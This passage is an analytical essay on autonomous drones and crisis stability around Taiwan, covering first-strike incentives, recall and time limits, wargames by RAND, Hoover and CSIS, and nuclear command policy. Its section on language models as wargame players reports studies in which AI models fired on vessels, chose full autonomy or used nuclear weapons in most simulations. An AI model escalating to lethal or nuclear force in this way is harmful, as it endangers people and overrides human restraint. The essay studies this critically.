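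### Speed and the reward for striking first

Michael Horowitz set out the main case against fast autonomous weapons in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". He argued that the fear of losing a war very quickly would push governments to strike first. Burgess Laird of RAND made a similar argument in 2020 about a crisis between the United States and Russia. A government whose rival's weapons decide at machine speed has less time to find out what is happening, so it may act on an early and mistaken warning.

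A simple calculation shows why this matters for crisis stability. Suppose a government values peace as highly as certain victory. It has a chance F of winning if it strikes first and a chance S if the enemy does. If it puts the probability of an enemy attack at p, striking first is better than waiting when F is greater than pS + (1 − p), or when p exceeds (1 − F) / (1 − S). The chances in the table are invented.

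| Forces | Chance of winning after striking first | Chance of winning after the enemy strikes first | Fear of attack at which striking first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forces, partly protected | 60% | 30% | Above 57% |
| Fast long-range drones parked within reach of each other | 80% | 10% | Above 22% |
| Hidden short-range drones that guard a coast | 30% | 60% | Never |

In the second row, a government has a reason to attack even if it thinks peace is much more likely than war. In the third, it does better to wait, however much it fears war. Which row applies depends more on the drones' range and how well they are hidden than on their autonomy.

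Taiwan's drone force could make a crisis less stable if it is easy to destroy on the ground. Ian Easton of the US Naval War College told the Wall Street Journal that a surprise attack on critical units could reduce the planned swarms to small raids. That vulnerability gives China a reason to strike early, before Taiwan disperses its launchers. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore want small mobile units that can hide during the first bombardment. Such units would help crisis stability as much as they would help win the war.

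Sacks, drawing on work by James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, argues that secret autonomous weapons increase the advantage of moving first, because each side is racing to develop measures and countermeasures. If American drones depended on a flaw in Chinese radar, for example, commanders would want to use them before China fixed it. Johnson has also warned that drone swarms make it more tempting to attack well-defended targets, because they are cheap and risk no crew.

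Horowitz later helped to shape Replicator. Hicks and Sherman say his advice especially influenced the judgement that the Pentagon could field thousands of drones in two years. This is compatible with his earlier warning, because using many drones need not mean making very fast decisions, and a fleet crossing 170 kilometres of water takes hours to arrive. Taiwan's defenders need autonomy mainly because of jamming, rather than for lack of time, which is why a ship's crew under missile attack needs it.

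### When two sides' software meets

In 2024, Michael Raska, a military analyst in Singapore, estimated that China was developing more than 50 types of drone and had tens of thousands of drones, perhaps ten times as many as Taiwan and the United States combined. American orders since then have probably narrowed the gap in small drones.

Chinese military writers expect AI to be used throughout what they call "intelligentized warfare". One of their ideas, which Sacks calls "latent warfare", is to place autonomous weapons near important targets before a conflict and activate them when it starts. If American forces found such weapons near a base, they would have to judge whether an attack was coming that night or the weapons would sit inactive for years.

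Nobody outside China knows how much autonomy it would give its drones. The Communist Party likes to keep tight control over its forces, which is a reason not to delegate decisions to software, but it might prefer software to its own officers, whose judgement it distrusts.

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, who wrote the 2015 study of autonomous weapons with Horowitz, compares the danger of two such forces meeting to the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That afternoon, an investment company used a program to sell a large number of contracts tied to American share prices. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster, and prices fell further.

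The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, before recovering most of the loss within minutes. The recovery began after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Each program had followed its own rules, but nobody had tested them together in those conditions.

Something similar could happen with patrol drones. Suppose American software sends two drones to meet each Chinese drone that approaches, and Chinese software sends three for every two American ones. Together these rules cause escalation, though each looks cautious on its own. One Chinese drone brings two American drones, which bring three Chinese, then six American, nine Chinese and so on. If each response takes a minute, 81 Chinese drones face 54 American ones after eight minutes, without either government changing its orders. If either side's rules allow it to fire when outnumbered,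 the shooting may start before a senior officer has seen what is happening.

Scharre thinks war is more dangerous than the stock market in this respect, because no referee can halt a war as an exchange can halt trading. Governments also cannot undo the sinking of a ship the way the exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of 2010. Rival militaries have even stronger reasons than rival traders to keep their software secret, so they can hardly test it together.

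The comparison is also weakened by the slower pace of combat between drones. Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts in a second, while drones have to fly or sail to each other and eventually run out of fuel and weapons, so commanders have more time to intervene than traders did. No military clash has yet resulted from two sides' autonomous weapons reacting to each other, so the danger is plausible but unproven. It seems greatest where many armed drones from both sides patrol close together for months, and smaller for weapons that stay in their launchers until an invasion begins.

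It would also be hard to work out afterwards what had happened. American regulators had access to the trading records from the flash crash, but still took almost five months to publish their explanation. Five years after the crash, prosecutors charged a British trader with contributing to it. Two governments on the edge of war would have only hours to find an explanation, and neither would see the other's records.

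### Restraint and recall

People can show restraint in ways that software may miss. A landing fleet might stop 90 kilometres from Taiwan while diplomats talk. A damaged warship might turn for home, or stop fighting to pick up sailors. An officer would probably recognise these acts, but a drone with orders to attack any ship in its area would attack in every case its programmers had not anticipated. Sacks cites a RAND wargame in which autonomous systems proved worse than people at interpreting such signals.

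Sacks also sees a risk on the Chinese side, drawing partly on an earlier study by Laird. Chinese military writers are confident in their ability to control escalation, but they pay little attention to which of their own warnings an enemy might mistake for the start of an attack. A limited Chinese strike meant to end a crisis could therefore trigger American drones instructed to respond to the start of an invasion.

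Stopping the drones is even harder once they have scattered. Suppose the two governments agree to a ceasefire while 2,000 Taiwanese and American drones are searching for ships. If 99 percent of the drones receive the order to stop, the other 20 will keep searching. One of them might then sink a ship, and China would have to decide whether its enemies had broken the agreement or lost contact with a drone.

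How long the danger lasts depends on the type of drone. An aerial drone with a range of 300 kilometres that flies at 185 kilometres an hour runs out of fuel in less than two hours. A drone boat with a range of 750 kilometres might run for about 19 hours at 40 kilometres an hour. An underwater drone that can travel 1,000 kilometres at walking pace could keep going for eight days, or much longer if it waits on the seabed. It is also the hardest to recall, because it may stay submerged and silent to avoid detection, as the underwater drones in Aquatic Tiger did.

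A recall function can create a weakness, because China could send the whole fleet home if it learned to imitate the recall signal. Designers can encrypt the signal, but commanders will still worry that someone has broken the encryption. Designers could instead make each drone stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. That would be much safer in a ceasefire, but China could then stop the drones with ordinary jamming.

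A fixed time limit avoids both problems. A timer inside the drone needs no radio link, so an enemy cannot jam it from a distance. A 1907 Hague convention already requires unanchored naval mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. A drone boat might similarly have to shut down its weapons after 12 hours. Some weapons would shut down just before they found a ship, but both governments would know when the last of them had become safe.

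### A declared zone or the freedom to follow ships into port

Taiwan could announce that its drones will attack only warships and transports within 80 kilometres of its coast, and only after an invasion begins. It could instead let them follow ships back to the mainland. There is a good military case for pursuit, because a ship loading troops in harbour is easier to find and hit than one at sea, and a ship that returns to port can soon bring more soldiers.

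| | Drones that stay within 80 kilometres of Taiwan | Drones that may follow ships into port |
|---|---|---|
| How China can avoid an attack | Keep its ships outside the zone | Destroy the drones |
| Ships they might hit by mistake | Neutral ships that ignore the warning | Ferries, foreign freighters and anything else in the harbour |
| What happens if the fleet retreats | The attack ends | The attack goes on |
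| Effect on the invasion | Threatens every crossing | Also disrupts loading and repairs |
| China's reason to strike first | Weak, unless it has already decided to invade | Strong, because its fleet is not safe at home |

The zone fits Schelling's argument better. It threatens only an invading force, so China can clearly avoid the threat by not invading, much as the ship defences described earlier threaten only someone who fires a missile. Drones that enter harbours would also bring the war to the mainland, and some Chinese naval bases host nuclear-armed submarines.

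The limit works only if China believes the drones will stay inside the zone. Pettyjohn and Campbell want aerial drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres and drone boats with a range of roughly 750, so that they can approach the fleet from several directions. The edge of the zone is only about 90 kilometres from the mainland, so the same drones could reach Chinese ports, and only their software would stop them. Chinese commanders could not inspect that software and would be rash to rely on it.

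A limit built into the hardware is easier to believe. A drone with a range of only 100 kilometres cannot reach the mainland from Taiwan's west coast, and Chinese engineers could work out its range from its size, engine and fuel tank. But Taiwan would have to launch it from a narrower strip of coast, which Chinese aircraft would be searching. Taiwan might sensibly give the greatest autonomy to its shortest-range drones and keep closer human control over any that can cross the strait.

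This also affects who should own the drones. American forces based hundreds of kilometres away need long-range weapons, which are bound to look more threatening to China. The leader of the China team in Aquatic Tiger thought that Beijing would treat Taiwan's use of underwater drones as part of a domestic conflict, but that an American attack with the same drones would probably lead to a wider exchange of fire. If that is right, short-range drones owned by Taiwan are the safer form of hellscape. But they do less to convince China that the United States would fight, which is why the Modern War Institute objects to relying on them.

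### Limits and incident agreements

Limits on area and time would need no treaty. Under Directive 3000.09, American weapons are already expected to stay within the area and time their commander intended. Garlauskas notes that the law on mines already restricts where a navy may lay them and requires it to notify other countries, although he treats this as a complication for autonomous underwater weapons. Publishing the general limits for a drone force in the strait would be useful for deterrence, because it would warn neutral ships and tell China how to stay out of danger.

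Limits of this kind cannot prevent clashes between patrols outside the zone. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed addressing those through an international agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other and would signal their intentions when they came close. The two navies also met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

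A modern version could limit how close drones may come to foreign craft and require them to back away when an encounter becomes crowded. In the patrol example, limiting each side to sending one drone to meet each approaching drone would stop the numbers from multiplying. The modern version could also provide a way to report a drone that had lost contact with its operators, as Tom Shugart's proposals would. The Straits Times reports that security experts in both countries have called for limits on military AI.

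Such an agreement would be harder to check than the 1972 agreement, because a sailor could see whether a Soviet ship had pointed its guns at his own, but nobody can see the rules inside a drone. Each side could still judge the other by what its drones did, and a side whose drones repeatedly came too close would be breaking the agreement whatever their software contained. That judgment would be harder to make when nobody knew whose weapon was involved.

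One of those occurred in the Aquatic Tiger wargame. A Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship, then exploded and sank, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The China team assumed that the United States was involved and went from a quarantine to war, declaring a full blockade and bombing Taiwanese bases. Garlauskas lists as an advantage of underwater drones that they are less attributable than crewed submarines. That may be an advantage for watching a coast, but an armed drone that cannot be traced to its owner is a worse deterrent, because China cannot tell what provoked the attack.

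## Two wargames: what players did with autonomous weapons in a crisis

Aquatic Tiger was mostly about what drones could do to an invasion fleet. Two other wargames focused more on the decision to let a weapon act by itself. In RAND's game, players could change how much freedom their machines had. In a game from Stanford's Hoover Institution, players advised the president on whether to switch on an AI defence for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Both games included human casualties, but RAND's resulted from the fighting during play, while Hoover's organisers wrote theirs into the script.

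### RAND's game: autonomy as a signal

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, describes the first game. Wong also discussed it in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if decisions were made at machine speed.

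Players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. The case for giving drones standing orders to attack an invasion fleet uses similar logic. For example, a Japanese commander might have drones around a disputed island that need human approval to fire, and switch them to firing automatically on anything that lands.

The brigade that Washington sent to West Berlin was a convincing signal partly because it was expensive and hard to withdraw. A commander can change the drones' setting in seconds without spending anything, and change it back just as fast. The only real drawback is the risk that the drones will now shoot at something by mistake. The signal is therefore believable only to the extent that it creates this risk, so a commander who wants to look more determined has to accept a greater chance of an accident.

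RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. According to Wong, the machines escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage. Signalling probably contributed, because a player who switches to automatic to show resolve also gives up the minutes in which somebody might have noticed that the other side was bluffing or had made a mistake.

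Before the game, the researchers wondered whether robots might fight only other robots without anyone caring much. Then the fighting killed people, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". Lin-Greenberg's experiments also found that people wanted harsher responses when a crew was aboard. If governments react the same way, they may tolerate losing machines only until someone dies, which could happen quickly in waters full of crewed ships.

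RAND concluded from the game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. These conclusions could both be true if allies and attackers judge the systems differently. An ally may be satisfied with drones that defend it as well as the aircraft they replaced, while an attacker may expect milder retaliation for destroying drones than for killing a crew. In that case, the United States could replace its crewed aircraft in Japan with drones without alarming Japan, and still make an attack on the drones more tempting to China.

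### Different mixes of people and machines

RAND also argues that the mix of human and artificial decision-makers on each side could change how a conflict escalates. Traditional deterrence depends mainly on people in one government understanding people in another. If both governments also have software that interprets events and makes decisions, there are four parties and six relationships between them. American officials and American software each have to interpret both Chinese officials and Chinese software. Each government also has to understand its own machines, which is easy to overlook, as in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

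A navy may fire a shot across another ship's bow to make it stop, and the table uses this example to show how the mix might matter. The outcomes in the table are hypothetical and don't come from RAND's game.

| Who fires the warning shot | Who responds to it | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | The captain recognises the warning, or misreads it under stress, and may have time to ask headquarters |
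| A person | Software | The software classifies the shot as an attack and fires back |
| Software | A person | The captain tries to work out what the other government intended, although nobody there chose to fire |
| Software | Software | Several more shots follow before either government knows about the first |

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Sacks cites the game for this point, but RAND lists the point among the implications for deterrence, separately from what it learned from the game. The prediction is reasonable, given how little an air defence computer could infer from a friendly aircraft's silence, but the game is not strong evidence for it. No real targeting software takes part in a tabletop game, so the organisers have to decide how fast the machines react and what they mistake for an attack. If the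 rules make the machines shoot back at once, the rules account for some of the fast escalation.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and its insights come from one wargame. The same players might have started shooting with slower weapons too, so nobody can tell from a single game how much of the escalation the automation caused. Tarraf and colleagues dealt with this problem in their ground-combat wargame by playing a baseline game first.

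One game can still reveal a possibility that analysts had missed. Wong quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. For example, a weapon's designers might see its autonomy setting as a purely technical choice, but the game shows that players may use it to send a message. It does not show how often real commanders would do so.

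### The Hoover game: an AI defence for a carrier group

The Hoover Institution's game was less open, but many teams played the same crisis, so the organisers could compare their choices. Its briefing for players, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), sets the crisis in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan advanced missiles, which would require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. China has responded with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and the United States has sent a carrier group led by the USS Ronald Reagan.

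By the time the players take over, the Chinese maritime militia, a state-backed force that often operates from fishing vessels, is manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships. Chinese fighters are flying over the ships and locking their missile systems on to them. An American destroyer with a mechanical fault is trying to return to port. When a helicopter brings it extra guards, the militia shoots at the helicopter with light weapons but does no damage. The carrier group's commander decides not to return fire.

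The commander then asks to use a new AI system that links all the group's defensive weapons. It chooses which targets to fire on first and distinguishes friend from foe. It can wait for a person to make the final decision or fire by itself. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The players learn that full autonomy makes the ships 25 to 30 percent more effective, because they can engage targets faster. If "more effective" means stopping more threats, a group that stopped 60 out of 100 with human approval would stop 75 to 78 without it.

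The players take the roles of senior officials, such as the deputy secretary of defense and the admiral in charge of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. They plan for the coming week, and the president gives them three priorities, in order: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. On a real Aegis ship, the captain can choose automatic engagement, possibly when missiles are already on the way. The game gives that choice to officials in Washington, who have more time, so it is weak evidence of how a captain would behave in the last 30 seconds.

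### Accuracy made no clear difference, but China's behaviour did

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 players in 48 teams. The players had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government. The organisers told each team, at random, that the weapon had high or low accuracy and its crews high or low training. The teams then recommended rules for using the weapon and chose from a list of other actions, which ranged from diplomacy and sanctions to military strikes and invasion.

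The second move began after the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had recommended, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The organisers randomly decided whether China then tried to escalate the crisis or maintain the status quo, and the teams planned a response.

After the weapon misfired and hurt Chinese people, China's posture had a statistically significant effect on what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crews' training did not. That is a reason to have ways of explaining an accident quickly. However, the players knew more than real officials would, because the script gave China a definite posture. In a real crisis, US officials would have to guess whether China's first angry statement meant that it wanted a wider conflict.

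The results for accuracy and training are harder to interpret, because an experiment of this size could easily have missed a real effect. If the organisers split the teams evenly, with 24 in each group, and about half of all teams were willing to let the weapon fire by itself, the two groups would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. With groups of that size, if better accuracy raised the share of willing teams from 40 to 60 percent, the experiment would miss the effect about seven times out of ten.

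The teams may also have had such firm views about human control that no plausible accuracy figure would have changed them. If officials pay little attention to a weapon's test results during a crisis, the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires beforehand is the best chance to stop an unreliable one.

A team's leanings seem to have mattered more than how the weapon was described. Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 percent chance of doing so again in the second, which followed an accident caused by their own side's weapon. For teams that first chose de-escalatory actions, the chance of turning aggressive was 65 percent, with a margin of error from 50 to 78 percent. Many of the actions classed as aggressive involved no shooting. The organisers could not assign temperaments at random, so the figures do not prove that a hawkish first choice caused the next one. But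 they suggest that a president's choice of advisers could affect a crisis more than a modest improvement in the weapon.

### A later session, played from the Chinese side

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, has run games on AI and escalation for several years, with players on both sides of the crisis. The Vox journalist Joshua Keating took part in autumn 2025 and describes the experience in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). He and his group, mostly congressional staffers and China specialists, played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which runs the country's armed forces. In the game, a Chinese naval commander wanted to turn on an AI system that was much like the American one and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests.

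All the groups chose to keep a human in the loop and stuck with that choice however dangerous the crisis became. This fits the idea that players firmly preferred human control, whatever the weapon's accuracy. But the evidence is one player's account of one session, and the people deciding for China were in Washington. Their choice shows what informed Americans think a cautious Chinese leadership would do, which may not be what Chinese officers would do.

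They had good reason to be unimpressed by 95 percent, because harmless boats would probably far outnumber attackers, just as friendly flights outnumbered missiles around Patriot. If only ten of 200 nearby boats were about to attack, about half of the boats the software identified as attackers would be harmless.

A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned anyway and fired on an American vessel, killing some of the people aboard and bringing the crisis close to war. A weapon that waits for a final human order should not be able to do that. Perhaps the fault bypassed the control or misled the person giving the order, as faulty equipment helped mislead the Gettysburg's captain. But if the accident happens whatever the players decide, the game cannot be used to judge whether requiring a human order would have made it less likely.

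The researchers scripted the misfire because they wanted to see how people would respond to one, and teams might otherwise have avoided it. Hoover's game is therefore better evidence about what happens after an accident than about what causes one. It also cannot test whether the AI system would have deterred the militia, because the organisers had already decided what the militia would do.

### The CSIS exercise: does a rival's AI make people more aggressive?

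CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that nobody had properly tested claims about AI and escalation, which usually relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames meant to illustrate a problem. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players represented Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The organisers invented the countries so that opinions about China or Russia would affect the results less.

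CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. It gave one group an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and told the other that those capabilities were unknown. Everything else was the same. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in each of three rounds, although the players did not know this.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Both combined diplomacy with information, economic or military measures and looked for ways to calm the crisis without seeming weak. The group that lacked an estimate put more effort into diplomatic contact to find out what Purple's AI could do. Not knowing what a rival's AI can do might therefore make people more careful, at least before shooting starts.

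Players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft to watch Purple, but some worried that its automated warning system would mistake the flights for preparation for an attack. CSIS thinks this is unlikely because software trained on past events would have data on countless surveillance flights and very few wars, so it should classify another flight as routine. That may be true of software that only predicts what is likely, but a warning system has to catch rare attacks, and its designers may accept many false alarms to avoid missing an attack. The British Tornado was lost to a false alarm of this kind.

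CSIS's evidence is too thin to support its claim that the first-round result runs contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With 14 or 15 players in each group, even a difference of 30 percentage points would probably not have been statistically significant. More importantly, no machine made decisions in the exercise, since people chose Green's moves and a script supplied Purple's. The result does not contradict RAND's, because CSIS tested how people react to information about a rival's AI, while RAND's game was about machines acting faster than people could manage.

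The later rounds involved real fighting. Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at Orange, and half got through, killing up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. Players then had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack: its sensors, data processing, communications, decision-making or weapons. In the third round, Purple hit Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and airfields. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once the two sides are fighting. So even by CSIS's account, the reassuring result applies mainly to the early part of a crisis.

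### What people around a table can establish

Analysts have long disagreed about what wargames are for. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021) describes how RAND's staff split in the 1950s between those who wanted to turn conflict into mathematics and those who saw wargaming as more of an art, a way to learn how people use intuition and judgement. RAND's game mostly follows the second approach, while Hoover and CSIS tried to make wargames work like experiments.

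An experiment needs many repetitions, which are expensive when every move needs experts. Suppose researchers wanted to test whether automatic weapons make a first shot more likely, using games in which people play both sides instead of facing a script. They would need about 24 games with automatic weapons and 24 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 40 percentage points. With two teams of five in each game, that is 480 people, more than twice Hoover's 214. Detecting a difference of 20 points would take almost 2,000 people.

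Scripts make a wargame easier to run because no team needs a live opponent, but they also remove the interaction that makes a wargame useful. Reddie (2024), a political scientist who studies wargames, notes in a lecture that wargames can capture strategic interaction in a way that surveys cannot. When every team faces the same Chinese response regardless of its earlier choices, a wargame becomes more like a survey with group discussion. In the Hoover game, a team that wanted to withdraw the carrier faced the same misfire as one that wanted to attack.

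The choice of players also matters. Reddie lists how elite players differ from others as an open question, along with the effects of the artificial setting. Hoover's players knew far more about national security than most volunteers would, but few people have advised a president during a crisis with China. Their decisions in the game also had no real military or career consequences.

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that games give players a strong bias towards action. People who have given up a day to manage a crisis may not want to spend it waiting, whereas a real official might gladly do nothing. This bias could make any of these games look more escalatory than a real crisis, with or without autonomous weapons. League and Dawson also criticize most of the self-described analytical wargames they have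 reviewed for lacking adequate controls or statistics.

The bias towards action is less of a problem when comparing two groups in the same game, because it affects both. Hoover's finding about China's posture is therefore more reliable than the finding that 65 percent of conciliatory teams later became aggressive. A real government might choose aggressive measures much less often than the players did, and still respond differently if China were trying to escalate.

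### Language models as players

AI players could make up for the shortage of human ones, since a computer can run hundreds of games in hours. These players are language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and they have little in common with the software that aims a Phalanx. So we can learn more from their choices about AI that might advise a commander than about a weapon that picks targets.

Lamparth and colleagues had three of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, play the Hoover game as simulated teams. All three are now long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to use the weapon fully automatically. This count gives every action equal weight, so a model can match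 people on most actions but still differ on one as serious as starting a war.

The simulated debates were poor, with characters making short statements and rarely disagreeing. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's choices. This was a serious failing in a substitute for human players, because real teams' leanings did seem to carry over from one move to the next.

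Another early comparison suggests that AI players are not always more aggressive than people. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team each advised on a simulated Taiwan crisis. The human team threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while the AI team recommended more defensive measures to minimize confrontation.

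More recent studies have produced alarming results, but researchers disagree about why. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to League and Dawson, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his simulations. Keating reports that Schneider has found similar results with popular chatbots, but that other researchers have steered models towards less escalatory choices through prompting.

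League and Dawson expected the same when they set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players on both sides. In their first test, the players set their own goals and avoided war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

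Researchers have offered three competing explanations. Payne blames the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the goals the game gives its players. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu.

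| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their own moves | No war in League and Dawson's first two tests | Nuclear use in their third test |
| Players choose from a menu | Not tested in either study | Nuclear use in 95% of Payne's simulations |

The top row suggests that a goal can be enough to make models use nuclear weapons, but League and Dawson ran each test only a few times and say they cannot separate the explanations. The bottom left cell would show whether a menu also makes models more likely to escalate when nobody has told them to win.

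The older Hoover results are some evidence that goals matter. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. The two newer models did not fire more often but became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. But the priorities made no significant difference in the second move, so they cannot explain everything the models did.

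Running the same model more times will not settle the question by itself. Lamparth and colleagues simulated 80 games for each version of their set-up, more than the 48 that people played, but all 80 came from one model with one set of biases. League and Dawson compare this to weighing something repeatedly on a faulty scale, which gives a consistent wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the state of the game. A model could also repeat Cold War strategy from its training data in this way.

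League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one unchanged model, varying only who sets the goals and whether there is a menu. This cheap test could show whether the 95 percent figure reflects the models or the game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also argues that abstract contests between models reveal little about how real crises escalate, and its author uses more concrete scenarios to explore possibilities rather than predict events. It will be harder to find out whether an AI player behaves like a real leader when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no such decisions for comparison.

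## Nuclear weapons: human launch decisions and the effect of autonomous conventional forces

A long-range nuclear missile can reach its target in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. The Navy dealt with short warning times in ship defence by letting Phalanx guns fire by themselves. But the US government insists on human decisions more firmly for nuclear weapons than for any others. It can do so because its missile submarines would probably survive a surprise attack, so a president does not have to respond at once. Other governments also rely on nuclear forces that are hard to find. If American drones could find those forces, their governments might feel they had to launch early, even if nobody had automated a nuclear weapon.

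### What the United States has promised

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Congress then included a related provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the provision and the Lima agreement as the same policy, but they cover different things.

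| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The information behind the president's decision, and carrying it out | Policy, which a president can change | Still the last formal review, but a new strategy review is under way |
| Lima statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political promise by two leaders | Neither government appears to have withdrawn it |
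| Section 1638, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | A law, but one that only states a policy | Apparently still in force |

These differences matter because a president bases the decision on what warning officers report. Under a narrow reading, the law and the Lima statement would let software produce the whole assessment, as long as people then made the decision and carried it out. The law also contains no penalty and no ban on funding. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and others would have barred spending on any system that let AI launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

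The 2022 commitment is the broadest and the easiest to change. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Pentagon began a less formal "nuclear strategy review", led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, instead of a new posture review. The association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that in August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, said declaratory policy would not change. That is only partly reassuring, because declaratory policy usually means what a government says about when it would use nuclear weapons, not how it would decide to.

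The review was still largely hidden from Congress in late November. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans* reports that two senators asked for a classified briefing on November 24.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls China's agreement a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) likewise argues that governments need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, they might require officers to confirm an attack with a second kind of sensor before anyone asks the president for a decision.

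### Why a president can wait

A president who waits to respond to a nuclear attack may lose the 400 or so American missiles in silos, whose fixed locations an enemy knows, just as a captain who waits too long to fire at an incoming missile may lose the ship. But the president would also have missiles on submarines. If eight American submarines were at sea, each carrying 20 missiles with four warheads apiece, an attack on the silos would leave those 640 warheads untouched. The president could then spend an hour or a day finding out what had happened and still retaliate.

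The United States keeps the option of launching its silo missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. That option puts the president back under time pressure, and nobody can recall the missiles if the warning is false. A president can decline to use the option because the submarines could still retaliate.

False alarms are a strong reason not to automate launch decisions. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the warning system raises a serious false alarm once every ten years. About 99 percent of its alarms are then false. If better software reduced false alarms to one a century, about 91 percent of all alarms would still be false. An automatic system would probably start a nuclear war by mistake long before it responded to a real attack.

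Even with submarines, an attack on Washington could kill the president, and crews would need a way to receive orders afterwards. The United States relies on a legal line of succession and airborne command posts for this. Soviet leaders had the same problem and considered a more automatic solution.

### Perimeter

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes how Soviet leaders late in the Cold War feared an American strike that would kill them before they could respond. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system nicknamed Dead Hand, which would have launched the surviving Soviet missiles automatically if it could not contact the leadership. It seems to have chosen a different system, Perimeter, which would give military officers the authority to launch but still require one of them to act.

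Geist and Lohn rely on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In Hoffman's account, leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country.

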